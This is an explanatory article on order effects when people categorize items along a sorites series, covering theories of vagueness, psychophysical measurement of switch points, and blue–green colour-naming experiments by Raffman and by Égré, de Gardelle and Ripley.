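# Order effects when people categorize items along a sorites series

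## Sorites series and how a shift in the boundary is measured

A sorites series is a row of items, each barely different from the next, that runs from a clear case of a vague word to a clear non-case. Examples are fifteen paint samples that pass from blue to green in small steps, and a thousand men lined up from bald to thick-haired. Anyone who sorts the series into two categories must change their answer somewhere, and psychologists have found that the point of change can depend on which end they started from. They call this an order effect. The effect matters wherever people see a gradual change one step at a time and from one end only, as when a friend's conduct slowly worsens, or when each new AI system does a little more without a person approving or directing each action.

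### Vague words and the paradox

A word is vague when no clear line divides the things it applies to from the rest. "Tall", "old", "heap" and "blue" are standard examples. Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, contrasts "Mary has 11 siblings", which counting settles, with "Mary has many siblings", which can stay unsettled after counting. An item is a borderline case of a vague word when competent speakers hesitate both to apply the word to it and to deny that the word applies. A man of 180 cm is a borderline case of "tall", and an elevator is a borderline case of "vehicle". People disagree about whether an elevator is a vehicle, and the same person may answer differently on two occasions.

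Borderline cases give rise to the sorites paradox, usually credited to the Greek philosopher Eubulides in the fourth century BC. The name comes from *soros*, the Greek for heap. Ten thousand grains of wheat make a heap, and taking one grain from a heap leaves a heap. Repeating that step 9,999 times leads to the absurd conclusion that a single grain makes a heap. The reasoning works equally well in reverse, from the premise that one grain does not make a heap to the conclusion that ten thousand grains do not make one either.

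The sorites paradox depends on the tolerance principle, a name that goes back to the philosopher Crispin Wright. Under this principle, if a vague word applies to one item, it applies equally to any item that differs from it only by a tiny amount. In symbols, with F for the vague word, if item n is F, then item n + 1 is F, for every n. If item 1 is F, it follows that every item in the series is F, including the last one, which plainly is not. But rejecting the principle is also counterintuitive, because classical logic then requires a sharp line at some particular n, where item n is F and item n + 1 is not, even though hardly anyone can tell the two patches apart.

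Philosophers disagree about whether to accept a sharp line in a sorites series. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) describes the epistemicists, who accept the line and hold that nobody can find out where it is. Diana Raffman holds that a vague word has many equally permissible stopping places. In a series of ballerinas' ages from 60 down to 20, a speaker may stop saying "old" at 33, 32 or 31.5 without making a mistake. The dispute affects how one interprets an order effect. If a person calls a patch blue when coming from the blue end and calls the same patch green when coming from the green end, an epistemicist would say that at least one answer is wrong, while Raffman would say that both can be competent uses of the words.

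### The forced march

The sorites paradox concerns heights, colours and numbers of grains in the abstract, and it arises even if nobody speaks. Terence Horgan's forced march adds a person, who must judge every item of a sorites series one by one, in order. At each step, tolerance favours repeating the last answer, because the new item is almost the same as the old one. But in a series that runs from blue to green, a person who always repeats will eventually call a plainly green patch blue. People therefore change their answer somewhere in the series, at the switch point. Égré points out in *Soritical Series and Fisher Series* that logic alone leads one to expect this change.

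Facts about forced marches do not solve the paradox. An early account by Raffman explained what happens in a speaker's mind at the moment of switching, and critics objected that it addressed only the forced march, not the abstract argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the partial reply that the paradox needs neighbours that differ only marginally, and "marginally" is already a notion about what people can notice. Even so, a record of where people switch is evidence about how they use the word "blue" and does not establish which premise of the argument is false.

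When people categorize a series of color patches in order, they can start from either end. A person who reaches the eighth of fifteen patches has just said "blue" several times in a row or "green" several times in a row, depending on where they began, even though the eighth patch is the same in both cases.

### Three patterns

Suppose 15 patches are numbered from 1, a clear blue, to 15, a clear green, and the property is greenness. Rising order runs from 1 to 15 and falling order from 15 to 1. A person sees the patches many times in random order and calls patch 8 green half the time. With repeated trials, the switch point is the patch at which both answers are equally likely, so this person's switch point in random order is 8. The numbers in this example are invented. Three things can happen when the same person sees the patches in rising or falling order.

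| Pattern | Random order | Rising order | Falling order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hysteresis | 8 | 9.5 | 6.5 |
| Enhanced contrast | 8 | 6.5 | 9.5 |
| Critical boundary | 8 | 8 | 8 |

A switch point of 9.5 in rising order means that the person says "blue" up to patch 9 and "green" from patch 10. In hysteresis, the starting category lasts longer, so the switch comes later than it does in random order. In falling order, a later switch has a lower number because the patches run from high numbers to low. Égré notes that one would expect hysteresis from people who keep their earlier classification for as long as they are unsure.

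In the opposite pattern, called enhanced contrast or negative hysteresis, the switch comes earlier than in random order. This might happen if patch 7 looked rather green after a run of pure blues. In the critical boundary pattern, the order makes no difference.

The random column is necessary because the two ordered series alone don't show how far each direction moved the switch point. Suppose a person switches at 8 in rising order, 5 in falling order and 8 in random order. Rising order had no effect, and falling order produced the whole gap of three patches. Without the random series, an experimenter would probably conclude that both directions delayed the switch, since the gap is the same as in the hysteresis row. Or suppose both ordered series give 9.5 and the random series gives 8. The person switched late on the way up and early on the way down, but without the random baseline the result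 would look like a critical boundary.

Random order gives a suitable baseline for two reasons. First, the person cannot tell what comes next. Tan and Pizlo (2005), in *Classical Psychophysical Methods*, attribute the bias of ordered series to the participant's full knowledge of the direction of change, and recommend random order as the remedy. Second, a patch in the middle of the series follows bluer patches about as often as greener ones, so any effect of the previous patch should roughly cancel out over many trials. Any such effect is still present on individual trials, so the baseline is an average over many different sequences of preceding patches.

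### From yes/no answers to a switch point

One march through the series gives only one switch point, and people are too inconsistent for that to be reliable. Experimenters therefore repeat the series or test many people, then calculate the proportion of "green" answers for each patch. Plotted against patch number, these proportions usually form an S-shaped curve, called a psychometric function, that rises from near 0 at the blue end to near 1 at the green end.

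In 1907, the mathematician Émile Borel gave a reason to expect such a curve. Égré illustrates the idea with "tall". Suppose speakers apply the word to anyone above some threshold, and the threshold varies according to a normal distribution with a mean of 180 cm and a standard deviation of 5 cm. Then a man of 175 cm counts as tall about 16 per cent of the time, a man of 180 cm half the time, and a man of 185 cm about 84 per cent of the time. The proportion of "tall" verdicts rises smoothly with height even though each verdict uses a sharp cut-off, because the cut-off varies.

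One common formula for the curve is the logistic function:

P("green" at patch x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(x − m)/s))

Here m is the switch point, where the formula gives one half, and s sets how gradual the change is. For each order separately, a computer finds the values of m and s that make the observed answers most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. It then compares the three values of m. With s set to 1, the hysteresis row of the table implies that the person calls patch 8 green on 18 per cent of rising trials, 50 per cent of random trials and 82 per cent of falling trials. The size of the effect is the horizontal distance between the rising and falling curves, here three patches. *Perceptual hysteresis effect* used the same measure, under the name "hysteresis distance", in a study that varied the brightness of part of an ambiguous cube.

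People sometimes blink or press the wrong key, and one such lapse can distort the fitted curve. In an example from Wichmann and Hill's *The psychometric function I*, an observer in a visual detection task gets the first 49 trials right at the strongest stimulus, then blinks on the fiftieth and guesses wrong. If the fitted curve has to reach 100 per cent, that one answer cuts its slope from 1.045 to 0.560 and raises its position parameter from 1.57 to 2.60. If the formula includes a small lapse rate, which Wichmann and Hill cap at 6 per cent, the position parameter changes only from 1.57 to 1.54. In yes/no tasks the same applies at the bottom of the curve, so a stray "green" at patch 2 can shift the estimated boundary considerably. An experimenter who ignores lapses could therefore mistake the effect of a few of them for an order effect.

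Even a well-fitted switch point is hard to interpret. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2019), in *The Do's and Don'ts of Psychophysical Methods for Interpretability of Psychometric Functions*, stress that the curve mixes what people perceive, how they decide and how they respond. In the standard model, a patch x produces an impression of greenness that varies around an average μ(x), with spread σ, and the person says "green" when the impression exceeds a criterion β. The probability of "green" is then Φ((μ(x) − β)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative bell curve, and the switch point lies where μ(x) equals β. Because the formula depends only on the difference between μ(x) and β, the curve shifts in the same way whether going through the series makes every patch look greener by a fixed amount or lowers the person's criterion for "green" by that amount. The yes/no answers alone therefore can't distinguish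 a change in how the patches look from a change in the standard for the word.

### The method of limits and its two errors

A third possibility is that only the answers change, while the look of the patches and the standard stay the same. Psychologists know this problem well from the method of limits, a procedure for measuring thresholds usually credited to Gustav Fechner's work of 1860. In one series, the experimenter starts with a stimulus well below the threshold, such as a light too faint to see, and raises the intensity in steps until the observer reports seeing it. In the next, the intensity starts high and falls until the observer no longer reports seeing it. Rising and falling series tend to give different thresholds. Fechner's successors treated the difference as a nuisance and averaged the thresholds to remove it, assuming that the errors behind it were symmetrical. Research on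 order effects studies this difference, so the errors they identified are possible explanations for its findings too.

Habituation is the tendency to repeat the last answer regardless of what one perceives. Suppose a person sees patches turn green at 8 in either order but repeats the previous answer for another patch or two. The switch points are then about 9.5 in rising order and 6.5 in falling order, the same as in the hysteresis row. Anticipation is the tendency to switch too soon because one knows the other color is coming. It puts the switch points at 6.5 in rising order and 9.5 in falling order, the same as for enhanced contrast. The category boundary stays at 8 in both cases. The two errors can also offset each other, so a person with both might show a perfect critical boundary.

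Hock and Schöner (2010), in *Measuring Perceptual Hysteresis with the Modified Method of Limits*, describe anticipation slightly differently, as an inference from the length of the trial. The observer reports a change because the series has gone on long enough for one to be due. This kind of anticipation can look like either hysteresis or enhanced contrast, even if the participant ignores the colours. A participant who always switches at the tenth patch shown will change at patch 10 in rising order and patch 6 in falling order, and will seem to show hysteresis. One who always switches at the seventh patch shown will change at patches 7 and 9, and will seem to show enhanced contrast.

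If experimenters stop each series at the first change of answer, probability alone makes the average threshold higher in falling series than in rising ones, as Herrick (1969) showed in *Psychophysical Methodology*. In the blue–green example, suppose the person's answers follow the logistic curve with m = 8 and s = 1, and each answer is independent of the others, so that order has no influence. In a rising series, the person may give a stray "green" at patch 5, 6 or 7, and the first one ends the series. The person then doesn't see the patches beyond 8, where a stray "blue" could have balanced it. If the switch point is taken as halfway between the last "blue" and the first "green", it averages about 7.2 in rising order and 8.8 in falling order. This difference looks like a sizeable enhanced contrast effect, even though the person has no order effect. Herrick concluded that the usual way of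 assessing habituation and anticipation was wrong. The bias disappears if the person judges all fifteen patches every time and the experimenter fits the curve to all the answers.

The modified method of limits that Hock and Schöner describe prevents habituation by having the observer watch a rising or falling series in silence and report only at the end whether the percept changed, so there is no earlier answer to repeat. Series stop at different places, and rising and falling ones come in random order. To keep observers from inferring the answer from a series' length, one experiment made every series nine steps long by repeating the first value. Observers watched two spots whose brightness changed in opposite directions. When the change is strong enough, people see one spot moving back and forth; when it is weak, they see no motion. For series ending at the same middle value, one participant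 saw motion through to the end of 90 per cent of the falling series but switched to seeing motion in only 42 per cent of the rising ones. This difference is hard to explain by habits of answering. One drawback for studying the sorites is that participants no longer commit to a verdict on each item, as a forced march requires.

Finally, uncertainty can produce a pattern that resembles hysteresis. People may not report a change until they are sure of it, which delays the switch in both directions. To test for this, Hock and colleagues asked in separate blocks of trials whether the first percept was ever lost and whether the alternative ever appeared. When participants judged which of two paths was longer, they stopped seeing the horizontal path as longer some steps before they started seeing the vertical one as longer. In between, the paths looked equal. Hock and colleagues also tested motion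 quartets, displays of flashing dots that people see moving either up and down or side to side, but never both ways at once. In these displays, the loss of one percept coincided with the appearance of the other, so hesitation could not explain the hysteresis.

Colour series are more like the path lengths than the flashing dots. A blue-green patch looks like something between pure blue and pure green rather than flipping from one to the other, and people hesitate over what to call it. Égré therefore allows that hysteresis in a colour series may reflect only a bias in judgment or response, though he then argues for a rivalry between two overlapping categories.

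## The blue–green reversal experiment of Lindsey, Brown and Raffman

Their theories of vagueness led the philosophers Hans Kamp (1981), Diana Raffman (1994) and Nicholas Smith (2008) to expect hysteresis in colour series, meaning that people on a forced march would keep using the first category past the middle of the series. Kamp ran an experiment with colour patches to look for the effect but did not publish it. Raffman later tested the prediction with Delwin Lindsey and Angela Brown, two psychologists at Ohio State University. In one condition of their experiment, the series reversed direction as soon as a person changed their answer.

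### Why contextualists expected a late switch

Kamp and Raffman were contextualists about vagueness, who hold that what counts as "blue" shifts slightly while people are talking or judging, and that the sorites paradox comes from overlooking these shifts. Hardly anyone disputes that the height needed to be "tall" differs between accountants and basketball players. Shapiro (2006), in *Vagueness in Context*, adds that the boundary moves within a single conversation, and that a competent speaker can sometimes either apply the word or not without misusing it.

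For Kamp, the context is the set of sentences the speaker has accepted so far. Once someone has called patch 7 blue, the context includes "patch 7 is blue". Patch 8 hardly differs from patch 7, so in that context it counts as blue too, and once the speaker accepts that, so does patch 9. Each judgement moves the boundary one patch further along, so the speaker keeps saying "blue" to patches they might have called green in random order. By the same reasoning, a speaker who sees the patches in falling order keeps saying "green" further towards the blue end.

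This has to break down before patch 15, which is plainly green. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains how Kamp's logic handles the problem. Each step of the form "if patch n is blue, then patch n + 1 is blue" is true in its own context. But adding the general statement that covers all the steps would make the context incoherent, because the same sentence would be both true and false. Kamp therefore counts the general statement as false, even though every instance of it is true, and this blocks the paradox. The reasoning predicts that a speaker will switch late, but not at which patch.

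Delia Graff Fara reached a similar view by considering when it is worth the effort to tell things apart. Someone choosing a cherry tree for the yard gains little by distinguishing two trees of almost the same height, so it makes sense to treat them as equally tall. Fara was an epistemicist and accepted a sharp boundary, but she thought it moves with the speaker's interests and never falls between the two items being considered. A person who compares each new patch with the last one would then have a reason to repeat the last answer. Smith's theory, by contrast, allows "this patch is blue" to be true to an intermediate degree. These theories all fit hysteresis, so we could not tell which is right by finding it.

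### Backward spread

Raffman (1994) also offered a more specific idea about what happens at the switch in *Vagueness without paradox*, using 50 patches that run from red to orange. Two neighbouring patches both look red when a person judges them as a pair, but they can look different when the person judges them singly. Kennedy (2006), in the seminar handout *Vagueness, Context Dependence and Interest Relativity*, explains that these are different tasks. Judging a pair means deciding whether two patches are the same, while judging a single patch means comparing it with a standard for red or orange. The tolerance principle seems right because people think of pairs, but on a forced march they judge single patches, so they can change their answer.

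But a person who calls one patch red and the next one orange still seems to have drawn a line between two patches that look alike. Raffman's solution was a "backward spread" of the new category. When the speaker switches, they become disposed to apply the new word to several of the preceding patches too, including ones they had just called red. The boundary moves back from the point of the switch, so the two neighbours are again in the same category.

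Kennedy works through an example with 100 chips. Before the switch, "if chip 45 is red, then chip 46 is red" is true because both chips count as red. After the speaker's state of mind changes, "if chip 46 is red, then chip 47 is red" is also true, but only because chip 46 no longer counts as red, and classical logic treats a conditional as true when its first part is false. Each conditional is true when the speaker considers it, but the conclusion that chip 100 is red doesn't follow, because "red" applied to more chips at the start than at the end.

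Raffman compared this change to seeing the duck-rabbit, a drawing that looks like a duck one moment and a rabbit the next, although the lines stay the same. Égré describes something similar with thirteen shades from red to orange. Shade 7 tends to look red to Égré at the end of a row of redder shades, and orange at the end of a row of more orange ones. This is one person's impression of shades shown side by side, and Égré adds that context often has the opposite effect, making neighbouring colours look more different.

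Kennedy was unsure whether "not tall" or "borderline tall" is the kind of psychological category that can take hold of a speaker in this way, and wondered whether saying "no" might be enough to cause the shift. If so, backward spread would be hard to distinguish from habituation.

### Turning the series back

An ordinary forced march cannot reveal a backward spread because the person never returns to the earlier patches, so Lindsey, Brown and Raffman showed those patches again.

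Participants judged shades between a clear blue and a clear green. They could answer "blue", "green" or, if neither word seemed to fit, "?". The shades came in random, rising or falling order, and in the reversal condition the series turned back as soon as the person switched answers. According to *Out of the blue*, University of Toronto Mississauga's report of a lecture by Raffman, when people had just gone from "blue" to "green" and saw the preceding patch again, they called it green, although they had called it blue a few seconds before.

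With fifteen patches, a person might say "blue" up to patch 9 and "green" at patch 10, then see patches 9, 8 and 7 again and call each of them green. This pattern is expected if there is backward spread. The pattern also shows that people did not simply repeat their earlier answer for a patch, either because they did not recognize the patch or because they did not feel bound by that answer.

Some reversals would happen by chance, however. The person in the earlier example has no order effect, gives independent answers that follow a logistic curve with m = 8 and s = 1, and can say only "blue" or "green". If the series turns back at the first "green", this person will call the preceding patch green about 28 per cent of the time, despite having just called it blue, and will call both of the two preceding patches green about 7 per cent of the time. So a single changed answer is weak evidence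 of a backward spread, while a long run of changed answers, or a single change that nearly everyone makes, is much stronger evidence.

Answering habits could also produce a long run. A person who tends to repeat the last answer will say "green" on the way back for that reason alone. So will a person who hasn't noticed that the series has turned and expects the patches to keep getting greener. Anticipation of this kind keeps people in the new category after a reversal, instead of making them switch too early. An experimenter could check for anticipation by telling participants when the series turns, or by turning it at unpredictable places.

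The experiment also compared ordinary runs in the two directions. Égré reports that the switch from "blue" to "green" came at a significantly different place from the switch from "green" to "blue", both within individual participants and across the group. In some cases the order also shifted where people began to answer "?". Raffman takes "?" to mean "borderline". Égré suggests defining the borderline region more broadly, to include every shade that people may call blue in one direction and green in the other. In the hysteresis example from the first section, with switch points of 9.5 and 6.5, patches 7, 8 and 9 would all be borderline, even for someone who never answered "?".

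Égré also asks why people who are unsure should keep their earlier answer, since uncertainty alone gives them no reason to prefer "blue" to "green". Perhaps the middle shades contain signs of both colours, and people go on using the signs that support their current category until the others become stronger. On this view, someone who noticed the blue in patch 9 a moment ago would start to notice the green in it after switching to "green".

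### Hysteresis and enhanced contrast in the same experiment

Raffman presented the study in the book *Unruly Words* (2014). A later essay, *Vagueness, Hysteresis, and the Instability of Color* (Raffman 2017), draws on the same kind of data and reports both hysteresis and enhanced contrast in people's use of vague words. A single reversal run can contain both enhanced contrast, which is an early switch, and hysteresis, which is a late one. In an invented example, a person's switch point in random order is 8. In rising order they already say "green" at patch 7, which is enhanced contrast. When the series turns back, they keep saying "green" through patch 4. Their return switch, at 3.5, comes far later than it would in random order, which is hysteresis.

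A person can take back an answer without showing hysteresis in the strict sense. Suppose someone says "blue" up to patch 9 and "green" at patch 10, then on the way back calls patch 9 green and patch 8 blue. They have reversed their verdict on patch 9, as Raffman expected. But because the series now runs from high numbers to low, their return switch at 8.5 comes slightly earlier than in random order. The changed answers in the reversal condition therefore do not confirm the prediction that people carry the first category past the middle. That prediction concerns the first switch, so only the ordinary rising and falling runs can test it.

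The study was weak evidence for hysteresis in the ordinary ordered runs. Égré, de Gardelle and Ripley (2013), in *Vagueness and Order Effects in Color Categorization*, treated it as a pilot with few participants and no standard measure of hysteresis for those runs. Their own colour experiments mainly found enhanced contrast. Égré had earlier described a significant gap between the two directions, which is more favourable to hysteresis. Still, with so few participants, the reversal result is better evidence for a backward spread than the ordinary runs are for a late first switch.

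In a 2017 essay, Raffman also uses the order effects in an argument about colours themselves. Some philosophers identify colours with physical properties, such as the proportion of light that a surface reflects at each wavelength. Their opponents have long pointed out that people disagree about which things are blue, and the usual reply is that each colour is a range of such properties, picked out by its effect on the visual system. In Raffman's experiment, though, the same person gave different answers about the same patch under the same lighting when only the order changed. Raffman concludes that if colours are what ordinary colour words name, they cannot be physical.

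The argument depends on treating both answers as correct. Someone who identifies colours with physical properties could say that patch 9 has one fixed colour, which the person misnamed on one of the two occasions. They could also say that speakers may call the patch's colour either blue or green, so only the choice of word has changed.

### From shifting contexts to permissible stopping places

Contextualists faced several other objections besides the complaint that backward spread does not address the abstract paradox. Jason Stanley argued that in some versions of the paradox, the meaning cannot change. In "Jack is tired now and Jill is too", both people have to be tired at the same time, because "now" keeps its reference when the speaker omits it. If "heap" behaved like "now", one could say "if that is a heap, then that is too" all along the series, and the meaning of "heap" would have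 to stay fixed. Stanley was arguing against Scott Soames, who compares vague words to words like "now". Raffman replied that vague words work differently. In "that elephant is big, and so is that flea", the speaker omits the second "big", yet the standard of size still changes.

Sweeney objects that contextualists have no reason to believe in the shifts they need, except that the shifts would solve the paradox. The reversal experiment is a partial answer, since it recorded people changing their verdict on a patch that had not changed. But people can change their verdict without any change in what the word applies to. *Vagueness: Two Myths* (2026) objects instead that even in a fixed context, an ideal jury of competent speakers would struggle to agree on a pair of neighbours where "fast" applies to one and not the other. If so, shifts of context can't be the source of vagueness.

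By 2014, Raffman had replaced contextualism with the multiple range theory, which starts from the jury's situation, with a fixed context and several places to stop. Åkerman explains in *Review of Diana Raffman, Unruly Words* that each competent way of applying a word is one of its "ranges of application". For "blue", the ranges might include patches 1 to 7, patches 1 to 8 and patches 1 to 9. "Patch 8 is blue" is then false relative to the first range and true relative to the other two.

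Every line of the sorites argument has to use the same range. Since each range has a last patch, the tolerance principle is false relative to every range, and the argument fails whether or not anyone is going through the series. Raffman can therefore answer the objection about the abstract paradox without relying on backward spread. On this account, the principle seems true because people confuse the claim that any particular place to stop saying "blue" is arbitrary with the claim that stopping there is a mistake, which does not follow from it.

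People may also be considering items in pairs, as in Raffman's earlier account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Sorites Paradox* gives the example of a person aged exactly 65. Speakers call this person old when they consider the age together with 65 years and one day, but middle-aged when they consider it with 65 years less one day. They always put both members of a pair in the same category, and change category between one pair and the next.

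In the multiple range theory, a speaker's switch no longer moves the boundary of the word. As Raffman puts it, "the semantics is multiple, not variable". The theory therefore differs from agent relativism, which Åkerman (2013) describes in *Forced-march Sorites arguments and linguistic competence* as the view that the point where someone would switch marks a borderline only for that person at that time. For Raffman, all the ranges of "blue" exist before anyone starts the series, and a person on a forced march uses one of them. Someone who stops saying "blue" at patch 9 on the way up and returns to it at patch 6 on the way back has used two. In the lecture, Raffman said that hysteresis lets people stop saying "blue" without imposing an unjustified boundary, because the patch just before the switch promptly becomes green as well.

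The theory also accounts for the "?" answer. Raffman defines a borderline case between blue and green as a shade that belongs to the series but is neither blue nor green. Competent speakers can classify such a shade as blue, green or borderline, and none of the three is the only correct answer. On Raffman's definition a borderline shade is not blue, so classical logic still applies. The usual view is instead that it is indeterminate whether the shade is blue.

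Order effects hardly test the multiple range theory, because it allows so many answers. It is compatible with hysteresis, enhanced contrast and a critical boundary, as long as people switch somewhere in the permissible part of the series. Raffman could therefore accept the later colour experiments without changing the theory. Kamp's reasoning is easier to test because it predicts the direction of the effect.

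Raffman has to add a condition to keep the permissible stopping places from having sharp limits of their own. If patches 6 to 10 were exactly the permissible ones, "blue" would have two hidden boundaries instead of one. So the phrase "range of application of 'blue'" must itself have several ranges of application, and so on without end. Åkerman doubts Raffman's claim that the resulting theory is still classical. A sentence about a middle patch is true relative to some ranges and false relative to others, and neither the meaning of "blue" nor the way people use it selects one range. Classical logic holds within each range, but the sentence as people use it has no single truth value.

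## Colour naming in order: the experiments of Egré, de Gardelle and Ripley

Paul Égré, Vincent de Gardelle and David Ripley looked for hysteresis in colour naming but found enhanced contrast. In the two experiments of *Vagueness and Order Effects in Color Categorization*, people who went through a series of colours in order changed their answer slightly early, whichever end they started from. Order made no difference when people compared each colour with two examples on the screen instead of naming it.

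### Naming a colour and matching it

In the first experiment, nineteen people judged coloured squares from two series of 15 shades, one between green and blue and the other between yellow and orange. They saw the shades in random, rising and falling order. In the naming task, they chose between two colour names. In the matching task, the two end colours of the series stayed in view, and people chose the one that the square resembled more.

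In the naming task, the ordered runs showed enhanced contrast. Someone going from blue to green began to say "green" a little sooner than in random order, and someone going from green to blue began to say "blue" a little sooner. In the matching task, the order had no effect.

The matching task helps to show whether going through a series changes how the squares look or only the standard for the word. If a run of blue squares made the next square look greener, that square should also look closer to the green end of the series, so people should switch early in the matching task too. They did not, so the order probably affected the standard for "green" or the way people chose their words. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the run might have changed the look of the end colours by the same amount, which would leave people's matches unchanged.

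One possible explanation is that naming relies on memory. To decide whether a square is blue, a person compares it with a standard built from earlier squares. After six strong blues, that standard may be a strong blue, so a greenish blue falls short of it. In the matching task, the standard is on the screen and stays the same. If this is right, people could stop their judgements from drifting by keeping a clear example of each category in view.

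However, the matching task both added the end colours and took away the colour words, so we cannot tell which change removed the order effect. Having people name the squares while the end colours stay in view would show which one did. The order effects on naming were also small, and with 19 participants the experiment could easily have missed a still smaller effect on matching.

An unpublished pilot by the same three researchers is another reason for caution. Égré (2011), in *Perceptual Ambiguity and the Sorites*, reports that in 2010 they showed people twenty shades between red and orange and asked whether the sentence "the shade is red" was true or false. To their surprise, the order made no significant difference. But they did find an order effect, hysteresis, in an earlier matching task with the same shades.

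In both the pilot and the first experiment, people switched earlier when naming colours than when matching them. In the pilot, they switched late when matching and showed no order effect when naming. In the first experiment, they showed no order effect when matching and switched early when naming. Perhaps naming brings the switch forward, while other details of the procedure, such as the size of the steps, move the switch point in both tasks. This is a guess based on two small studies.

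### A shift of one shade or less

In the second experiment, 26 people judged one colour name at a time, agreeing or disagreeing with a sentence that applied the name to a square they saw. Enhanced contrast appeared again, so the effect does not depend on having to choose between two names.

The experimenters expressed the switch points as fractions of the series, with 0 at one end and 1 at the other. In one comparison, people switched at 0.48 in rising order and 0.52 in falling order. In another, they switched at 0.47 and 0.54. A series of 15 shades has 14 steps, so the gaps of 0.04 and 0.07 are roughly half a step and one step.

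These shifts are small. Suppose people's answers follow the logistic curve of the earlier blue–green example, with s set to 1. With the smaller gap, they would call patch 8 green on about 57 per cent of rising runs and 43 per cent of falling runs. With the larger gap, the figures would be 60 and 36 per cent. At patch 3, a clear blue, the two directions would differ by less than one percentage point. Order matters for the few shades in the middle, where it makes one answer somewhat more likely.

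The direction of the shift counts against Kamp's account, which predicted that people would switch late. Even a small delay would have fitted the account, but people switched early, both when choosing between two colour names and when judging a single name.

### Kalmus and the expectation of change

Kalmus had already found enhanced contrast in colour naming in 1979. Participants named colour patches that passed gradually from one colour to a neighbouring one, and they switched names closer to the colour they started from. *Perceptual Ambiguity and the Sorites* describes the study, which a reviewer had brought to Égré's attention, and points to two features that might have produced the result.

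Kalmus told people that they would see a transition from one colour to the next, and suspected that this made most of them expect a change. This would be the error of anticipation, known from the method of limits. Participants in Raffman's reversal experiment received no such warning.

Kalmus also changed the patches by hand, which left several seconds between one patch and the next. Pace matters in at least one other kind of display, the motion quartet. Scott Kelso, who studies how patterns form in perception and movement, reports that Hock and colleagues found less hysteresis in motion quartets when the display changed more slowly. Kelso attributes this to competition between people's tendency to keep the percept they already have and the percept's tendency to change spontaneously, which has more time to take effect in a slow series. This would explain why Kalmus did not find hysteresis.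 It is less clear why a slow pace should make people switch earlier in the series than they do in random order, so expectation seems the better explanation for enhanced contrast.

Expectation could have affected the 2013 experiments too. People went through the same series several times and could learn which way it ran and roughly where it would end. Switching only a quarter to half a shade too soon in each direction would have been enough to produce the gaps in the second experiment.

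The matching task is some evidence against this explanation. Its ordered runs were just as predictable, so a general habit of switching too soon should have shown up there too. But the end colours may have curbed the habit. Someone tempted to answer "green" at patch 7 could look at the two ends and see that the patch was still closer to blue. The naming task gave people no end colours to compare, so expectation may have affected their answers only in that task.

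### Agreeing that a square is blue and not blue

In the second experiment, people also judged two compound sentences, one calling the square "blue and green" and the other "blue and not blue". They agreed with these sentences mainly in the middle of the series, and the order of the shades had only a weak effect on their answers.

A person can agree that a turquoise square is "blue and green" without contradiction, because turquoise has something of both colours and the ranges of the two words may overlap. "Blue and not blue" is harder to accept, because it is false in classical logic whatever the colour of the square.

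"The square is blue and not blue" is also false according to supervaluationism, a theory on which a vague word has many acceptable sharp definitions and a sentence is true if it is true under all of them. Cobreros (2011), in *Supervaluationism and Classical Logic*, gives the example of Martin, who is exactly one year old. "Martin is a baby" is true if "baby" means "less than one year and one second old" and false if it means "less than one year old", so the sentence is neither true nor false. But "Martin is a baby or Martin is not a baby" is true under every definition. Similarly, "the square is blue and not blue" is false under every definition, so supervaluationists have to explain why people agree with it.

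Participants might have taken the sentence to mean that the square is blue in one respect and not in another, or that it is hard to say whether it is blue. In *Perceptual Ambiguity and the Sorites*, Égré likewise doubts that a word and its negation apply to a borderline case in exactly the same respect. A person may instead see the square as blue at one moment and not blue at the next, and call it both because they notice their judgement is unstable.

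### Strict and tolerant uses of a word

Égré, de Gardelle and Ripley sought to explain their results with a theory that Égré and Ripley had developed with Pablo Cobreros and Robert van Rooij. According to this theory, people can use a vague word strictly or tolerantly. A patch is strictly blue if every patch similar to it, including itself, is blue in the ordinary classical sense. It is tolerantly blue if at least one patch similar to it is blue in that sense. The definitions for "not blue" work the same way.

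Suppose that in an invented series of 15 patches, patches 1 to 8 are classically blue and the rest are not, and that two patches are similar if they are at most two places apart. Patch 6 is strictly blue, because patches 4 to 8 are all classically blue. Patch 7 is not strictly blue, because it is similar to patch 9, which is not classically blue. Patch 10 is tolerantly blue, because it is similar to patch 8, which is classically blue.

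| Patches | Strictly blue | Tolerantly blue | Strictly not blue | Tolerantly not blue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–6 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 7–10 | no | yes | no | yes |
| 11–15 | no | no | yes | yes |

Patches 7 to 10 are the borderline cases. They are both blue and not blue in the tolerant sense, and neither in the strict sense. "Blue and not blue" is therefore tolerantly true of only these patches, which fits the agreement with that description in the middle of the series. On this theory, that agreement can count as a correct use of the words.

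The theory also keeps a weak form of the tolerance principle, which says that any patch similar to a strictly blue patch is at least tolerantly blue. Patch 6 is strictly blue, for instance, so patch 7 is tolerantly blue. But patch 7 isn't strictly blue, so the principle can't be applied again to reach patch 8. The sorites argument therefore stops after one step, even though no strictly blue patch is similar to a strictly not blue one.

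If a person considers only patches 6 and 7, both are strictly blue, since each is similar only to itself and to the other. If the person considers only patches 8 and 9, neither is strictly blue and neither is strictly not blue. In both cases the two patches are classified the same way, which matches people's reluctance to call one of two similar patches blue and the other not blue when they see them together.

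### Why a careful speaker switches early

To predict which word people will use for patches 7 to 10, which the table leaves open, the experimenters borrowed optimality theory from linguistics. In this theory, speakers follow several ranked rules and break a lower one when it conflicts with a higher one. Here, the rules are to be accurate and to be informative, and accuracy ranks higher. A strict use of "blue" is more informative than a tolerant one because it leaves the listener with fewer possible patches, six instead of ten in the example.

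The ranking leads to an early switch for a speaker who goes through the example in rising order and treats "green" as equivalent to "not blue". From patch 1 to patch 6, "blue" is strictly true, so it is accurate and as informative as possible. Patch 7 is the first that differs noticeably from the clear blues. Calling it "blue" would be inaccurate, because the speaker has used the word strictly so far and the patch isn't strictly blue. Calling it "green" in the tolerant sense would be true but less informative, because "green" would then cover the nine patches from 7 to 15 and not just the five that are strictly green. Accuracy ranks above informativeness, so the speaker switches to "green" at patch 7.

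In falling order, the same speaker applies "green" strictly, from patch 15 to patch 11, and switches to "blue" at patch 10. The speaker shows enhanced contrast, with switch points at 6.5 in rising order and 10.5 in falling order, on either side of the classical line at 8.5.

The account also fits the weak order effects on "blue and not blue". That sentence is tolerantly true of patches 7 to 10 and strictly true of none. Whichever end a person starts from, they disagree with it at first, can agree at the borderline patches, and have to disagree again after them. The patches where they can agree are the same in both directions.

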